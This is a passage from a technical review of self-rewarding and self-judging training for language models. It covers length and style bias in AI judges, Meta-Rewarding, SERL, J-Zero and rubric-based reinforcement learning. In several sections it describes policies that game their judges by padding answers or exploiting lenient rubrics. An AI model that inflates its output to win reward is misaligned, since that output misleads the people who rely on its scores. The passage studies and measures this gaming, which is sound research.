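The resulting win rate depends on both the quality of the answers and compliance with the length limit. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of the comparisons. Llama 3 8B Instruct exceeded it on 7.0% and won 22.5%. Since only answers within the limit can win, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% of the comparisons in which it complied, and Llama won about 24%. These figures measure quality more closely, but GPT-4 Turbo may have complied more often on prompts that were easier for it.

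Preference training can leave a model poor at following length limits. After ordinary DPO, Llama 2 70B exceeded them on 65.8% of prompts. If a self-rewarding model's win rate changes from one round to the next, the violation rate (the share of answers over the limit) is needed to tell whether the answers improved or the model just got better at staying within the limit. Answers can also be padded up to the limit, which may be an advantage if the judge favors longer answers.

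### Style control in human arenas

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to people's votes. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added terms for answer length and Markdown formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists, to the formula behind its ranking. With these terms, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$
P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_k c_k f_k\Big)
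$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' ratings, $f_k$ is the normalized difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $c_k$ is that feature's effect on votes. The ranking changed with the correction. Arena found that length was the dominant factor and that formatting mattered much less.

Here, all models share one length coefficient, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each model. Sharing it reduces the positivity problem, because other models supply the missing variation in length. But it assumes that an extra paragraph is worth the same whichever model writes it. If one model adds useful examples and another repeats itself, the adjustment underrates the first and overrates the second.

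LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may accompany better answers. The same problem applies to length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a separate human ranking that also controls for loading time. These rankings show what voters prefer after removing the average effect of style. They need many votes, so they are more practical for a finished model than for every round of a self-rewarding loop.

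### Prompts that need only a short answer

Verbosity is easiest to identify when a few words are enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 such prompts. Of these, 126 ask for a simple fact, 118 for one line of code, and 60 are so unclear that a model should just ask what the user means. Each comes with a minimal sufficient answer, such as "Jupiter" for a question about the largest planet in the solar system. The score is the number of extra characters:

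$$
\text{excess} = \max(0,\ \text{answer length} - \text{minimal length})
$$

Each model's score is the average of its median excess length in three categories. Among 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score at 22.7 characters, and many newer and more capable models wrote more. GPT-5.2 had a median excess of 190 characters on unclear prompts but only 21 on code, while GPT-4.1 mini had 30 on unclear prompts and 155 on code. A self-rewarding loop could therefore make answers wordier on one kind of request without affecting another.

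No judge scores the answers, so length bias cannot affect the result. But Borisov and colleagues do not check whether the answers are correct, and an empty answer would get a perfect score of zero. This is less of a problem for comparing existing models, because they chose factual and coding prompts that nearly any modern chat model should get right. It would be a serious problem for judging a new training method that might damage the model. They plan to add prompts for which detail is useful, since a low score on the current set does not show that a model can write at length when it should.

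### Testing a self-rewarding run

A team that runs a self-rewarding loop can combine these methods. It needs a fixed set of test prompts and an outside judge that stays the same throughout, ideally one that has done well on a padding test. After each round, it would log:

- **Length and formatting:** the average and median answer length, the share of answers shorter than the baseline's, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists.
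- **Training pairs:** how often the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and by how much.
- **Win rates:** the raw and length-controlled rates against the usual baseline.
- **Matched comparison with M1:** the win rate when the current model and the starting model answer under the same word limits, for example 50, 150 and 400 words. The team discards pairs that differ in length by more than 10% and records how many it discards and how often each model exceeds the limit.
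- **Short-answer prompts:** the excess length and the share of correct answers.
- **Prompts that need detail:** the share of required points that the answer covers accurately, from a list written before training starts.

The share of answers shorter than the baseline's shows when the length-controlled win rate has begun to extrapolate. As a remedy, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking the model for answers of several lengths, which allows comparisons at lengths it no longer chooses by itself. The log should also include formatting, because it can grow in the same way as length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.2 3B to prefer answers with three bold sections over answers with two. The average number of bold sections in the model's own answers rose from 5.9 to 81.1.

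The last three measures in the list help to distinguish the possible causes of a rising raw win rate:

| What has changed | Win rate against M1 at matched length | Excess on short-answer prompts | Required points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity only | About 50% | Rises | Flat |
| Better answers at the same length | Above 50% | Flat | Flat or rises |
| Useful extra length | About 50% | Flat | Rises |
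| Better answers and verbosity | Above 50% | Rises | Flat or rises |
| Useful extra length and verbosity | About 50% | Rises | Rises |

The coverage test is needed because a comparison at equal length can miss useful additions such as the warning about rice. It should not be the only test, since a model could cover more points by listing everything it knows. If the model answers short prompts correctly less often while excess length falls, shortening its answers has made them worse.

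Comparing each round with M1 makes gradual progress easier to detect than comparing it with the round before. With 800 matched pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. A 2-point gain in a single round would be hard to distinguish from chance, but three such gains would produce a 56% win rate against M1, which is outside that margin. Human raters should also compare some of the matched pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 10 points, so this check could reveal a large disagreement with the judge but not a small one.

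None of the self-rewarding experiments described so far reported all of these measures. In the Mistral 7B Instruct run, for example, only a test of the longer answers' content could have shown whether the added text was useful or padding.

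## Training the judge with a meta-judge

In the original loop, the model learned to judge from a fixed set of grading examples, and later rounds trained it only on its answers. In 2024 Tianhao Wu and colleagues at Meta, Berkeley and New York University added training for the judge to the loop. In their method, described in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model has a third role as meta-judge, comparing two judgments of one answer and picking the better one. They expected that if the model's judging didn't improve along with its answers, training would either stall or teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

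### One round of Meta-Rewarding

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. Each round then used 5,000 prompts.

1. The policy wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. As judge, the same model graded every answer 11 times with the five-point prompt from the original loop, and the researchers averaged the scores.
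3. They chose one preferred and one rejected answer from the seven, using a rule that takes length into account (explained below).
4. For each prompt, they took the answer whose 11 scores varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. As meta-judge, the model compared the judgments of that answer two at a time and decided which applied the scoring scale more accurately.
5. They converted the results into a rating for each judgment. The highest-rated judgment became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one.
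6. DPO trained the model on the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together.

Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compared each pair in both orders, so a single prompt could require 110 comparisons. Each judgment is a short text that ends in a score, so DPO trains the judge's reasoning as well as its scoring.

The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. If $B_{mn}$ is the credit that judgment $m$ earned against judgment $n$, the ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that maximize

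$$
\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)
$$

A judgment rated one point above another should win about 73% of their comparisons. The credits also correct for the meta-judge's preference for whichever judgment comes first. If judgments in first position win 60% of all comparisons, a win from first position earns 0.4 and a win from second position earns 0.6. A judgment that wins in both orders earns 1.0 in total. If the meta-judge picks the judgment in first position both times, each judgment earns 0.4, so neither gains an advantage.

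The experiment ran for four rounds, but only the first two trained the judge. Rounds 3 and 4 used answer pairs alone. Wu and colleagues say that the meta-judge's remaining position bias kept the judge from improving further in round 3.

### The length rule

To offset the judge's length bias, Wu and colleagues treat answers with scores near the top as equally good and choose the shortest of them. They treat answers near the bottom as equally bad and reject the longest. A number $\rho$ sets the width of these two tiers as a fraction of the score range:

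$$
\text{top tier: } S \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}), \qquad \text{bottom tier: } S \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})
$$

Suppose the seven answers to a prompt have these average scores and lengths:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.91 | 4.82 | 4.64 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.09 | 3.91 |
| Length (characters) | 2,600 | 1,900 | 1,500 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 |

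The scores span exactly one point. With $\rho = 0.3$, the top tier starts at 4.61 and contains A, B and C, of which C is the shortest. The bottom tier ends at 4.21 and contains F and G, of which F is the longer.

| $\rho$ | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected, length | Chosen minus rejected, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | G | +1,200 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | B | G | +500 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | C | F | −900 | 0.55 |

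In this example, a narrow tier weakens the push toward longer answers and a wide one reverses it. But a wider tier also reduces the difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers. The rule guarantees a difference of only $1 - 2\rho$ of the score range, which is 80% at $\rho = 0.1$ and 20% at $\rho = 0.4$.

The rule doesn't distinguish padding from useful content. Answer C might score 0.27 points below A because the judge rewarded A's padding, or because C left out something useful. In the second case, choosing C trains the policy to omit useful content. The tiers also widen with the score range, so with the same $\rho$ the rule can ignore a difference of 0.3 points on one prompt and only 0.06 on another.

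### Results at nearly constant length

Wu and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length rule available but no judge training. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score on Arena-Hard.

| | $\rho$ | Length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | – | 1,899 | 22.57% | 22.92% | 20.6% |
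| After grading examples | – | 1,943 | 25.10% | 25.47% | 24.2% |
| Baseline, round 1 | 0 | 1,983 | 27.12% | 26.93% | 23.2% |
| Baseline, round 2 | 0 | 1,940 | 29.77% | 30.38% | 26.3% |
| Baseline, round 3 | 0 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% | 28.2% |
| Baseline, round 4 | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% | 27.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 0 | 1,949 | 27.62% | 27.85% | 25.1% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 0.32 | 2,001 | 33.29% | 32.66% | 27.4% |
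| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 0.32 | 2,064 | 37.24% | 35.45% | 27.6% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.45% | 39.44% | 29.1% |

Over the whole experiment, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% while answers grew by 5%. On Arena-Hard, the score rose by 8.5 points and the answers became slightly shorter. Length growth therefore explains little of the improvement, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' run with Mistral 7B Instruct.

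Most of the improvement came from the ordinary self-rewarding loop rather than from training the judge. When Wu and colleagues scored the untrained Llama 3 themselves, they got a length-controlled win rate of 24.57% instead of the 22.92% in their table, probably because of a different prompt template. From that baseline, the total gain is about 15 points. The grading examples account for 1 point, the ordinary loop for 10, and the meta-judge for the remaining 4.

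Even those 4 points are uncertain. After round 3, the baseline was only 0.6 points behind on the controlled rate and slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Nearly all of the difference appeared in round 4, when neither run was training the judge. A better judge could have a delayed effect, since it chooses the pairs for later rounds, but the runs also differed in other ways. Meta-Rewarding used a stronger length rule from round 2 onward, and in round 2 the researchers kept its model after four passes through the training data but kept the baseline's after one.

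Unexpectedly, the baseline's answers barely changed in length in rounds 2 and 3, while its controlled rate rose by 8 points. The length rule was off ($\rho = 0$), and the researchers report a filter on long answers only for round 1. So self-rewarding training can improve a model without making its answers longer, even without a length correction. The starting model may be part of the reason, since Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers also kept their length under ordinary DPO in Lu, Li and colleagues' experiment.

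Selecting the answer pairs in round 1 with an outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, worked less well than using the model's own judgments. The length-controlled win rate fell from 25.47% to 24.63% with Starling, but rose to 27.85% with Meta-Rewarding. Wu and colleagues suspect that Starling favored longer answers, but they do not report how long the resulting model's answers were.

### The fourth round with and without the length rule

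To test the rule, the researchers repeated round 4 with different settings. They also tried a simple filter that discarded any pair whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters.

| | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline after round 3 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0$ | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
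| Round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |
| Round 4, filter | 1,982 | 33.33% | 32.90% |
| Meta-Rewarding after round 3 | 2,064 | 37.24% | 35.45% |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0$ | 2,212 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 2,127 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.35$ | 2,067 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.4$ | 2,003 | 39.45% | 39.44% |

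With $\rho = 0.3$, the baseline's raw rate fell by 2.6 points and its controlled rate rose by 1.0, the opposite of the changes without the rule. Wu and colleagues conclude that turning the rule off makes answers longer and lowers the controlled rate.

The changes in the controlled rate are too small to support the second half of that conclusion. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 35% has a margin of error of up to 3.3 points. The margin for a difference between two models can reach 4.7 points, though it is smaller if both tend to win on the same prompts. AlpacaEval's software calculates standard errors for both rates, as *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) notes, but Wu and colleagues leave them out of their tables. Their two scores for the untrained Llama 3 differ by 1.65 points, which suggests how much the evaluation setup alone can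 matter. They also ran each setting only once, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

The ablation does support the claim that the raw rate follows length. Both rates come from the same verdicts, so chance tends to move them together, and the difference between them varies less than either rate. The raw rate was 1.4 points above the controlled rate without the rule and 3.9 points below it with $\rho = 0.3$. The stronger rule shortened the average answer by 257 characters, an eighth of its length, with no measurable loss in the controlled rate. This suggests that the extra text did little for quality as GPT-4 judged it, although the ablation could have missed a loss of a few points.

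The 2024 preprint and the version published in 2025 both give the answer length of the Meta-Rewarding run without the rule, 2,212 characters, but not its win rates. We therefore don't know whether Meta-Rewarding would have kept its lead over the baseline without the rule. The missing win rates suggest that the researchers picked $\rho$ by looking at answer length and evaluated only the model that came out near 2,000 characters. A stronger rule in round 4 doesn't explain the lead by itself, because the baseline with $\rho = 0.3$ still reached only 35.83%. But no baseline run used the stronger rule from round 2 onward, as Meta-Rewarding did.

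### Biases in the meta-judge

The meta-judge preferred longer judgments, just as judges often prefer longer answers. Because the same model writes both judgments and answers, Wu and colleagues worried that this preference would make its output wordier in general. They therefore discarded judgment pairs whose chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in round 1 or 1,000 in round 2.

The meta-judge's second bias was toward higher scores. When two judgments of an answer gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 2. Training on these choices pushed the judge toward higher scores, which explains the rise in its average score from 4.1 to above 4.7 mentioned earlier. The judge also started to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its prompt asked for whole points. Wu and colleagues see a benefit in this, because fractions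 can separate good answers that would otherwise tie.

The bias toward high scores might also lead a judge to penalize padding less. Under the five-point scale, a judgment of 4 and a judgment of 5 may differ on the last point, which requires an answer without extraneous information. A meta-judge that nearly always prefers the 5 would then train the judge to award that point more freely. Wu and colleagues did not examine which points the judgments differed on, so this is a guess.

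The third bias concerned position. The judgment shown first won 44% of all comparisons in round 1 and 68% in round 2. When both judgments gave the same score, its share rose from 48% to 88%. The credit system largely cancels such verdicts, since each judgment wins once when shown first. But that leaves few comparisons in which the meta-judge's assessment of the reasoning affects the ratings, and the scores determine most of the verdicts that don't cancel.

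### Whether judge training reduced length bias

Wu and colleagues measured how often the judge agreed with GPT-4 and with human raters, but they never measured its length bias directly, for instance by having it score padded and unpadded versions of the same answer. One of the GPT-4 tests used the 170 fixed pairs mentioned earlier. In the other, the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice.

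| Agreement | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fixed pairs: baseline | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4, fixed pairs: Meta-Rewarding | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4, judge's best and worst: baseline | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4, judge's best and worst: Meta-Rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
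| Human raters: baseline | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Human raters: Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Judge training helped most in round 2, when Meta-Rewarding led the baseline by 6.7 points on the responses the judge itself chose as best and worst, the test closest to how the loop uses its judge. But by round 4, the baseline had caught up without any judge training. The judge's agreement with human raters peaked in round 2 and then returned to its starting level. The results on the fixed pairs have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so they don't show a clear difference.

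Higher agreement with GPT-4 would not prove that length bias had fallen, either, because GPT-4 may itself rate longer answers higher. AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 judge, so a judge that agrees more with GPT-4 could raise the win rate even if people didn't prefer the resulting answers.

The lengths in the ablation give some indirect evidence that judge training did not reduce length bias. If it had, Meta-Rewarding's answers would be expected to grow less than the baseline's and to need a smaller $\rho$ to hold their length steady. Without the rule, round 4 added 148 characters to Meta-Rewarding's answers and 96 to the baseline's. With $\rho = 0.3$, Meta-Rewarding's answers still grew by 63 characters, while the baseline's shrank by 161. Holding length steady required a $\rho$ of about 0.35 for Meta-Rewarding and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the baseline.

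There are other possible explanations. The trained judge's scores cluster near the maximum, which changes how many answers fall into each tier. Meta-Rewarding's answers may also vary more in length, or its longer answers may really be better. With one run per setting, the evidence is weak. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the meta-judge reduced the judge's length bias. There is little reason to expect this from the training signal, because both judgments in a pair concern the same answer, and the meta-judge could correct length bias only by noticing that one of them had overlooked padding.

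### Rewarding a judge for consistency

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later trained the judge with reinforcement learning instead of a meta-judge. In *SERL*, they used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as both policy and judge. The policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward depends on how often it wins. The comparisons also rank the four answers, and each judgment earns +1 if its winner ranks above its loser and −1 if it ranks below.

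The controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90% while average length fell from 3,100 to 3,017 characters. Without the reward for judging, the rate reached only 54.50%, so judge training added 5.4 points. That is more than in Wu and colleagues' experiment, though both results come from single runs.

A consistency reward does not discourage length bias, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Ou and colleagues control length separately, by counting only comparisons between answers whose lengths differ by less than about 20% and giving shorter winners extra credit. When they removed this control from a run on news summaries but kept the judge's reward, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few rounds of training, while with the control they stayed near 600. This growth happened despite the judge training and a prompt that listed conciseness as a criterion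 and told the judge to ignore length.

Ou and colleagues also ran Meta-Rewarding on Qwen3 8B as a comparison:

| Qwen3 8B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 52.37% | 54.73% | 53.79% | 53.76% | 52.45% |
| Win rate | 55.07% | 55.93% | 55.08% | 55.49% | 54.37% |
| Length (characters) | 3,100 | 3,081 | 2,642 | 2,664 | 2,617 |

Answers became 16% shorter, but the controlled rate ended where it had started. Ou and colleagues did not replicate the original experiment exactly. They left out the initial training on grading examples, because it would have brought in outside information, and they started from Qwen3 8B, a much stronger model than Llama 3. Still, the result suggests that the large gains on Llama 3 depended on the starting model, the grading examples or both.

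Some joint training gives the judge even less guidance. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one of the judge's rewards depends on whether a program can read the score from its output. This reward keeps the system running but cannot teach the judge to recognize padding.

### Labels that do not come from the judge

Another approach is to train the judge on preferences from outside the loop. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed three kinds of data in one GRPO run: problems with checkable answers, open-ended prompts for which the model graded its own answers, and answers that people or other models had already ranked. On the ranked answers, the model's reward was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of answer pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order.

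When its training data included ranked answers, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 85% on RewardBench, a public test of judging ability. Without them, it scored 62.39%, not far above the untrained model's 57.22%. Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot become a reliable judge from its own signals alone. But outside preferences can introduce their own length bias, since longer answers often win in such data. The team reports an AlpacaEval score of 44.84 for the joint model and 42.24 with a separate reward model, but does not report answer lengths, so length could account for some of the difference.

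Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use labels based on how the answers were produced. Their system has three models. A "challenger" writes hard tasks, a "solver" answers them and a judge scores the answers. The judge trains on two kinds of pairs:

- **Solver over challenger:** both models answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has trained to answer well.
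- **Assembled over direct:** the solver answers a task in smaller parts, the challenger combines the parts, and the result counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

These labels are sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 checked them and agreed with 87.9% of the first kind at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21.1% of the second kind in the first round, but with 70% to 80% in later rounds, once the solver could handle the smaller tasks. These errors can still do less harm than a judge's own, because they do not simply repeat the judge's existing preferences.

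*J-Zero* also contains the most direct test of whether joint training makes a judge less dependent on style. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes "easy" pairs, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" pairs, in which the better answer is plainer than the worse one. A judge that is swayed by style will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones. Over ten rounds, accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on hard pairs and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on easy pairs, narrowing the gap from 12.3 points to 6.8. General improvement in judging would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the judge probably came to rely less on style. Style covers more than length, though, and Chu and colleagues do not test padding separately.

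Training the judge also helped the policy. With a frozen judge, Qwen3 4B improved about as much for three rounds as it did with a judge that kept training, but then it leveled off. Its final average on three open-ended benchmarks was 16.37, compared with 20.81 when the judge kept training. One of the three is the length-controlled win rate, and another adjusts for style on some of its prompts, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The judge in *J-Zero* is a separate reward model that had already been trained on large amounts of preference data. The result therefore supports updating the judge, but it doesn't show that a model can correct its own length bias from scratch.

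*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) measures how such updates affect length. The reward comes from a discriminator, a model that learns to tell expert answers from the policy's. When the discriminator stayed frozen, the policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator came to rank them above the expert answers more than 90% of the time. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator to the policy's latest answers, they grew only from 553 to 648 tokens. If the policy starts to pad its answers, a refitted discriminator can learn to associate padding with the policy and stop rewarding it. This correction needs expert answers, which a purely self-rewarding loop does not have.

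*EvoLM* (2026) and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) keep the judge frozen and train a rubric generator alongside the policy. The generator writes the criteria the judge uses to grade each answer.

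## Reinforcement learning on self-graded rubrics

From 2025 on, several research groups replaced the judge's single five-point score with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one, and trained the policy with GRPO instead of DPO. In the self-graded version, the judge is the policy or a frozen copy of it. Many studies of rubric training use an external judge, so their results apply to self-grading only indirectly.

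### How a checklist turns content into reward

Yuan and colleagues' judge prompt applied the same five steps to every request. A rubric can instead list what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain, with points for each item and sometimes negative points for faults. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, calculate the reward as

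$$
S = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}
$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The formula divides the points earned by the most an answer could earn, and the researchers clip the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the rice question gives 5 points for the storage time, 1 for the closed container and 4 for the warning about rice left out overnight, and subtracts 3 for padding. If the policy writes these four answers, GRPO standardizes their rewards as follows:

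| Answer | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Short plus padding | 3 | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| With the warning | 10 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| With the warning plus padding | 7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |

A checklist is less vulnerable to plain repetition than a single score is, because each criterion earns credit only once. But the last answer, despite its padding, still scores higher than the short one, and GRPO then makes all of its tokens more likely, including the padding. Without the penalty, the last two answers would get the same score.

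Many rubrics give more weight to content than this one does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easy to list facts an answer should mention but hard to list every way it could be bloated, off-topic or subtly wrong.

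This imbalance favors long answers. Once an answer meets a presence criterion, adding text rarely makes it fail that criterion and may help it meet another. A yes-or-no penalty for wordiness applies only once, so an answer that has already incurred it can keep growing without losing more points.

### Qwen3 32B as its own judge

Ye and colleagues at Ant Group trained Qwen3 32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench conversations and tested it on the 1,000 hard ones. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 32 prompts and checked them against the rubrics, which averaged 11 criteria per prompt, making about 1,400 judgments in total. The run lasted about 1,250 steps, with no KL penalty and a cap of 6,144 tokens per response.

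For comparison, they ran the same training with a frozen copy of the original Qwen3 32B as the judge. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's standard judge, scored the final models on the hard conversations:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with the current policy as judge, grading temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Trained with the current policy as judge, grading temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |
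| OpenAI o3 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 | 0.462 |

The grading temperature controls how random the judge's output is. Ye and colleagues found that it hardly affected accuracy, so the difference of 0.014 between the two self-graded runs may be due to chance. The self-graded runs' lead over the frozen judge is about three times as large, but it also comes from single runs.

With either kind of judge, responses grew until they reached the length cap, which took at most 700 to 800 steps. The loss function averages over all tokens in a group of answers, which may have added the length effect described earlier.

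The model's grading also improved slightly. HealthBench includes a test that compares a judge's verdicts with those of physicians, using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Training with the frozen judge raised the score from 0.670 to 0.675. In the self-graded run, the score rose and fell with response length. Ye and colleagues describe this as a virtuous cycle in which longer output improves grading and better grading improves training. The evidence for this cycle is weak. Changing only the sampling temperature moved the untrained model's score between 0.668 and 0.671, and GPT-4.1 scores 0.709, so a gain of 0.005 is modest. Length and grading accuracy could also have changed together because both depend on how far training had progressed.

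The trained model did much better on completeness and on context awareness (fitting the answer to the user's situation). Its communication quality declined, and Ye and colleagues say the longer answers were less concise, clear and readable. Communication criteria made up only about 6% to 9% of the rubrics in their samples, so this decline reduced the model's reward only slightly.

### Whether the gains after the cap separate quality from length

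The self-graded model's score kept rising after its training responses had reached the length cap, so the later gains can't come from longer training responses. The run with the frozen judge reached the same cap but ended with a lower score, which also suggests that length doesn't explain all of the self-graded model's improvement.

But length could still have affected the test. The cap during testing was 32,768 tokens, more than five times the training cap, so test answers had room to keep growing. Qwen3 32B also reasons before it answers, and if the length figures include this reasoning, the visible answer could have grown while the reasoning shrank, leaving the total the same. The judge is another weakness, because the scores that kept climbing came from Qwen3 32B, which grades this material leniently. It gave the untrained model 0.288, where GPT-4.1 gave 0.147. However, GPT-4.1's final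 scores were also high, and in the run with the frozen judge its scores rose, as those of the more lenient judges did.

Even if test answers stopped growing, the later gains could mean that the model covered more rubric items in the same length. That would be an improvement if users needed those items, but it would not show that answers had to be 6,000 tokens long to include them. Comparing answers of matched length from the step 800 model and the final model, judged both with and without the rubric, would have helped to distinguish better answers from ones that only covered more of the rubric.

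The experiment shows that a self-graded model can keep improving on a rubric without its training responses getting longer. It does not show how much of the earlier growth in length was useful, though the decline in communication quality suggests that some of it was not.

### Frozen self-judges

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. They argue that models are often better at recognizing good answers than at writing them, so a policy can learn from its own judgments without a larger model's knowledge. Their main change is to divide the reward among the tokens of an answer, whereas standard GRPO gives every token the same credit.

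When the judge decides that an answer meets a criterion, the method calculates how strongly each token influenced that verdict. For token $t$, it multiplies the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability. This gives an influence score $b_t$, which determines the token's share of the reward $r$:

$$
r_t = r\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}
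$$

The parameter $\tau$ controls how evenly the method spreads the reward. Each token then gets credit for its own share plus the shares of all later tokens.

Crediting each passage with the reward earned from that passage onward should discourage padding at the end of an answer. Suppose an answer has four equally long passages. The first earns 0.5, the third earns 0.3, and the second and fourth are padding that earns nothing. The credits are 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, with an average of 0.35. If the other answers in the group have a similar average, training makes the closing padding less likely. But the second and third passages get the same credit, slightly below average, even though only the third is useful. So the method may shorten answers partly by penalizing useful material that comes late.

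With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, *Grad2Reward* scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, compared with 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 67.0 for RuscaRL, a method that uses rubrics to guide exploration. On HealthBench, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 3.8 points higher with *Grad2Reward* than with RuscaRL. These comparisons test ways of using the reward, so they do not show whether a self-judge can match a larger one. The test judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, may also have been too generous. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested a judge they list as Qwen3-30B-A3B on medical answers, it gave credit on 37.1% of all criteria where the majority of three stronger models gave none.

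In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026), the frozen self-judge compares answers in pairs on one criterion at a time instead of grading each answer separately. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In the creative writing runs, a new criterion joins the rubric every 100 steps and gets half the total weight, to keep the policy from exploiting any one criterion for long. Three professional annotators compared stories from the trained Qwen3 4B with stories from the original and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. They judged complete stories, so that figure would include any preference for longer ones.

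When the rubric stayed fixed, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not improve consistently. Models trained on one criterion each kept improving on that criterion, but their overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

A formula in their paper helps explain how a judge can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The expected gain in quality over a randomly chosen answer is

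$$
\text{gain} = \mu\,\nu
$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two answers, and $\nu$ is the judge's probability of picking the better one minus 0.5, with more weight on pairs that differ more. Motwani and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, a small training step changes average quality in proportion to this gain.

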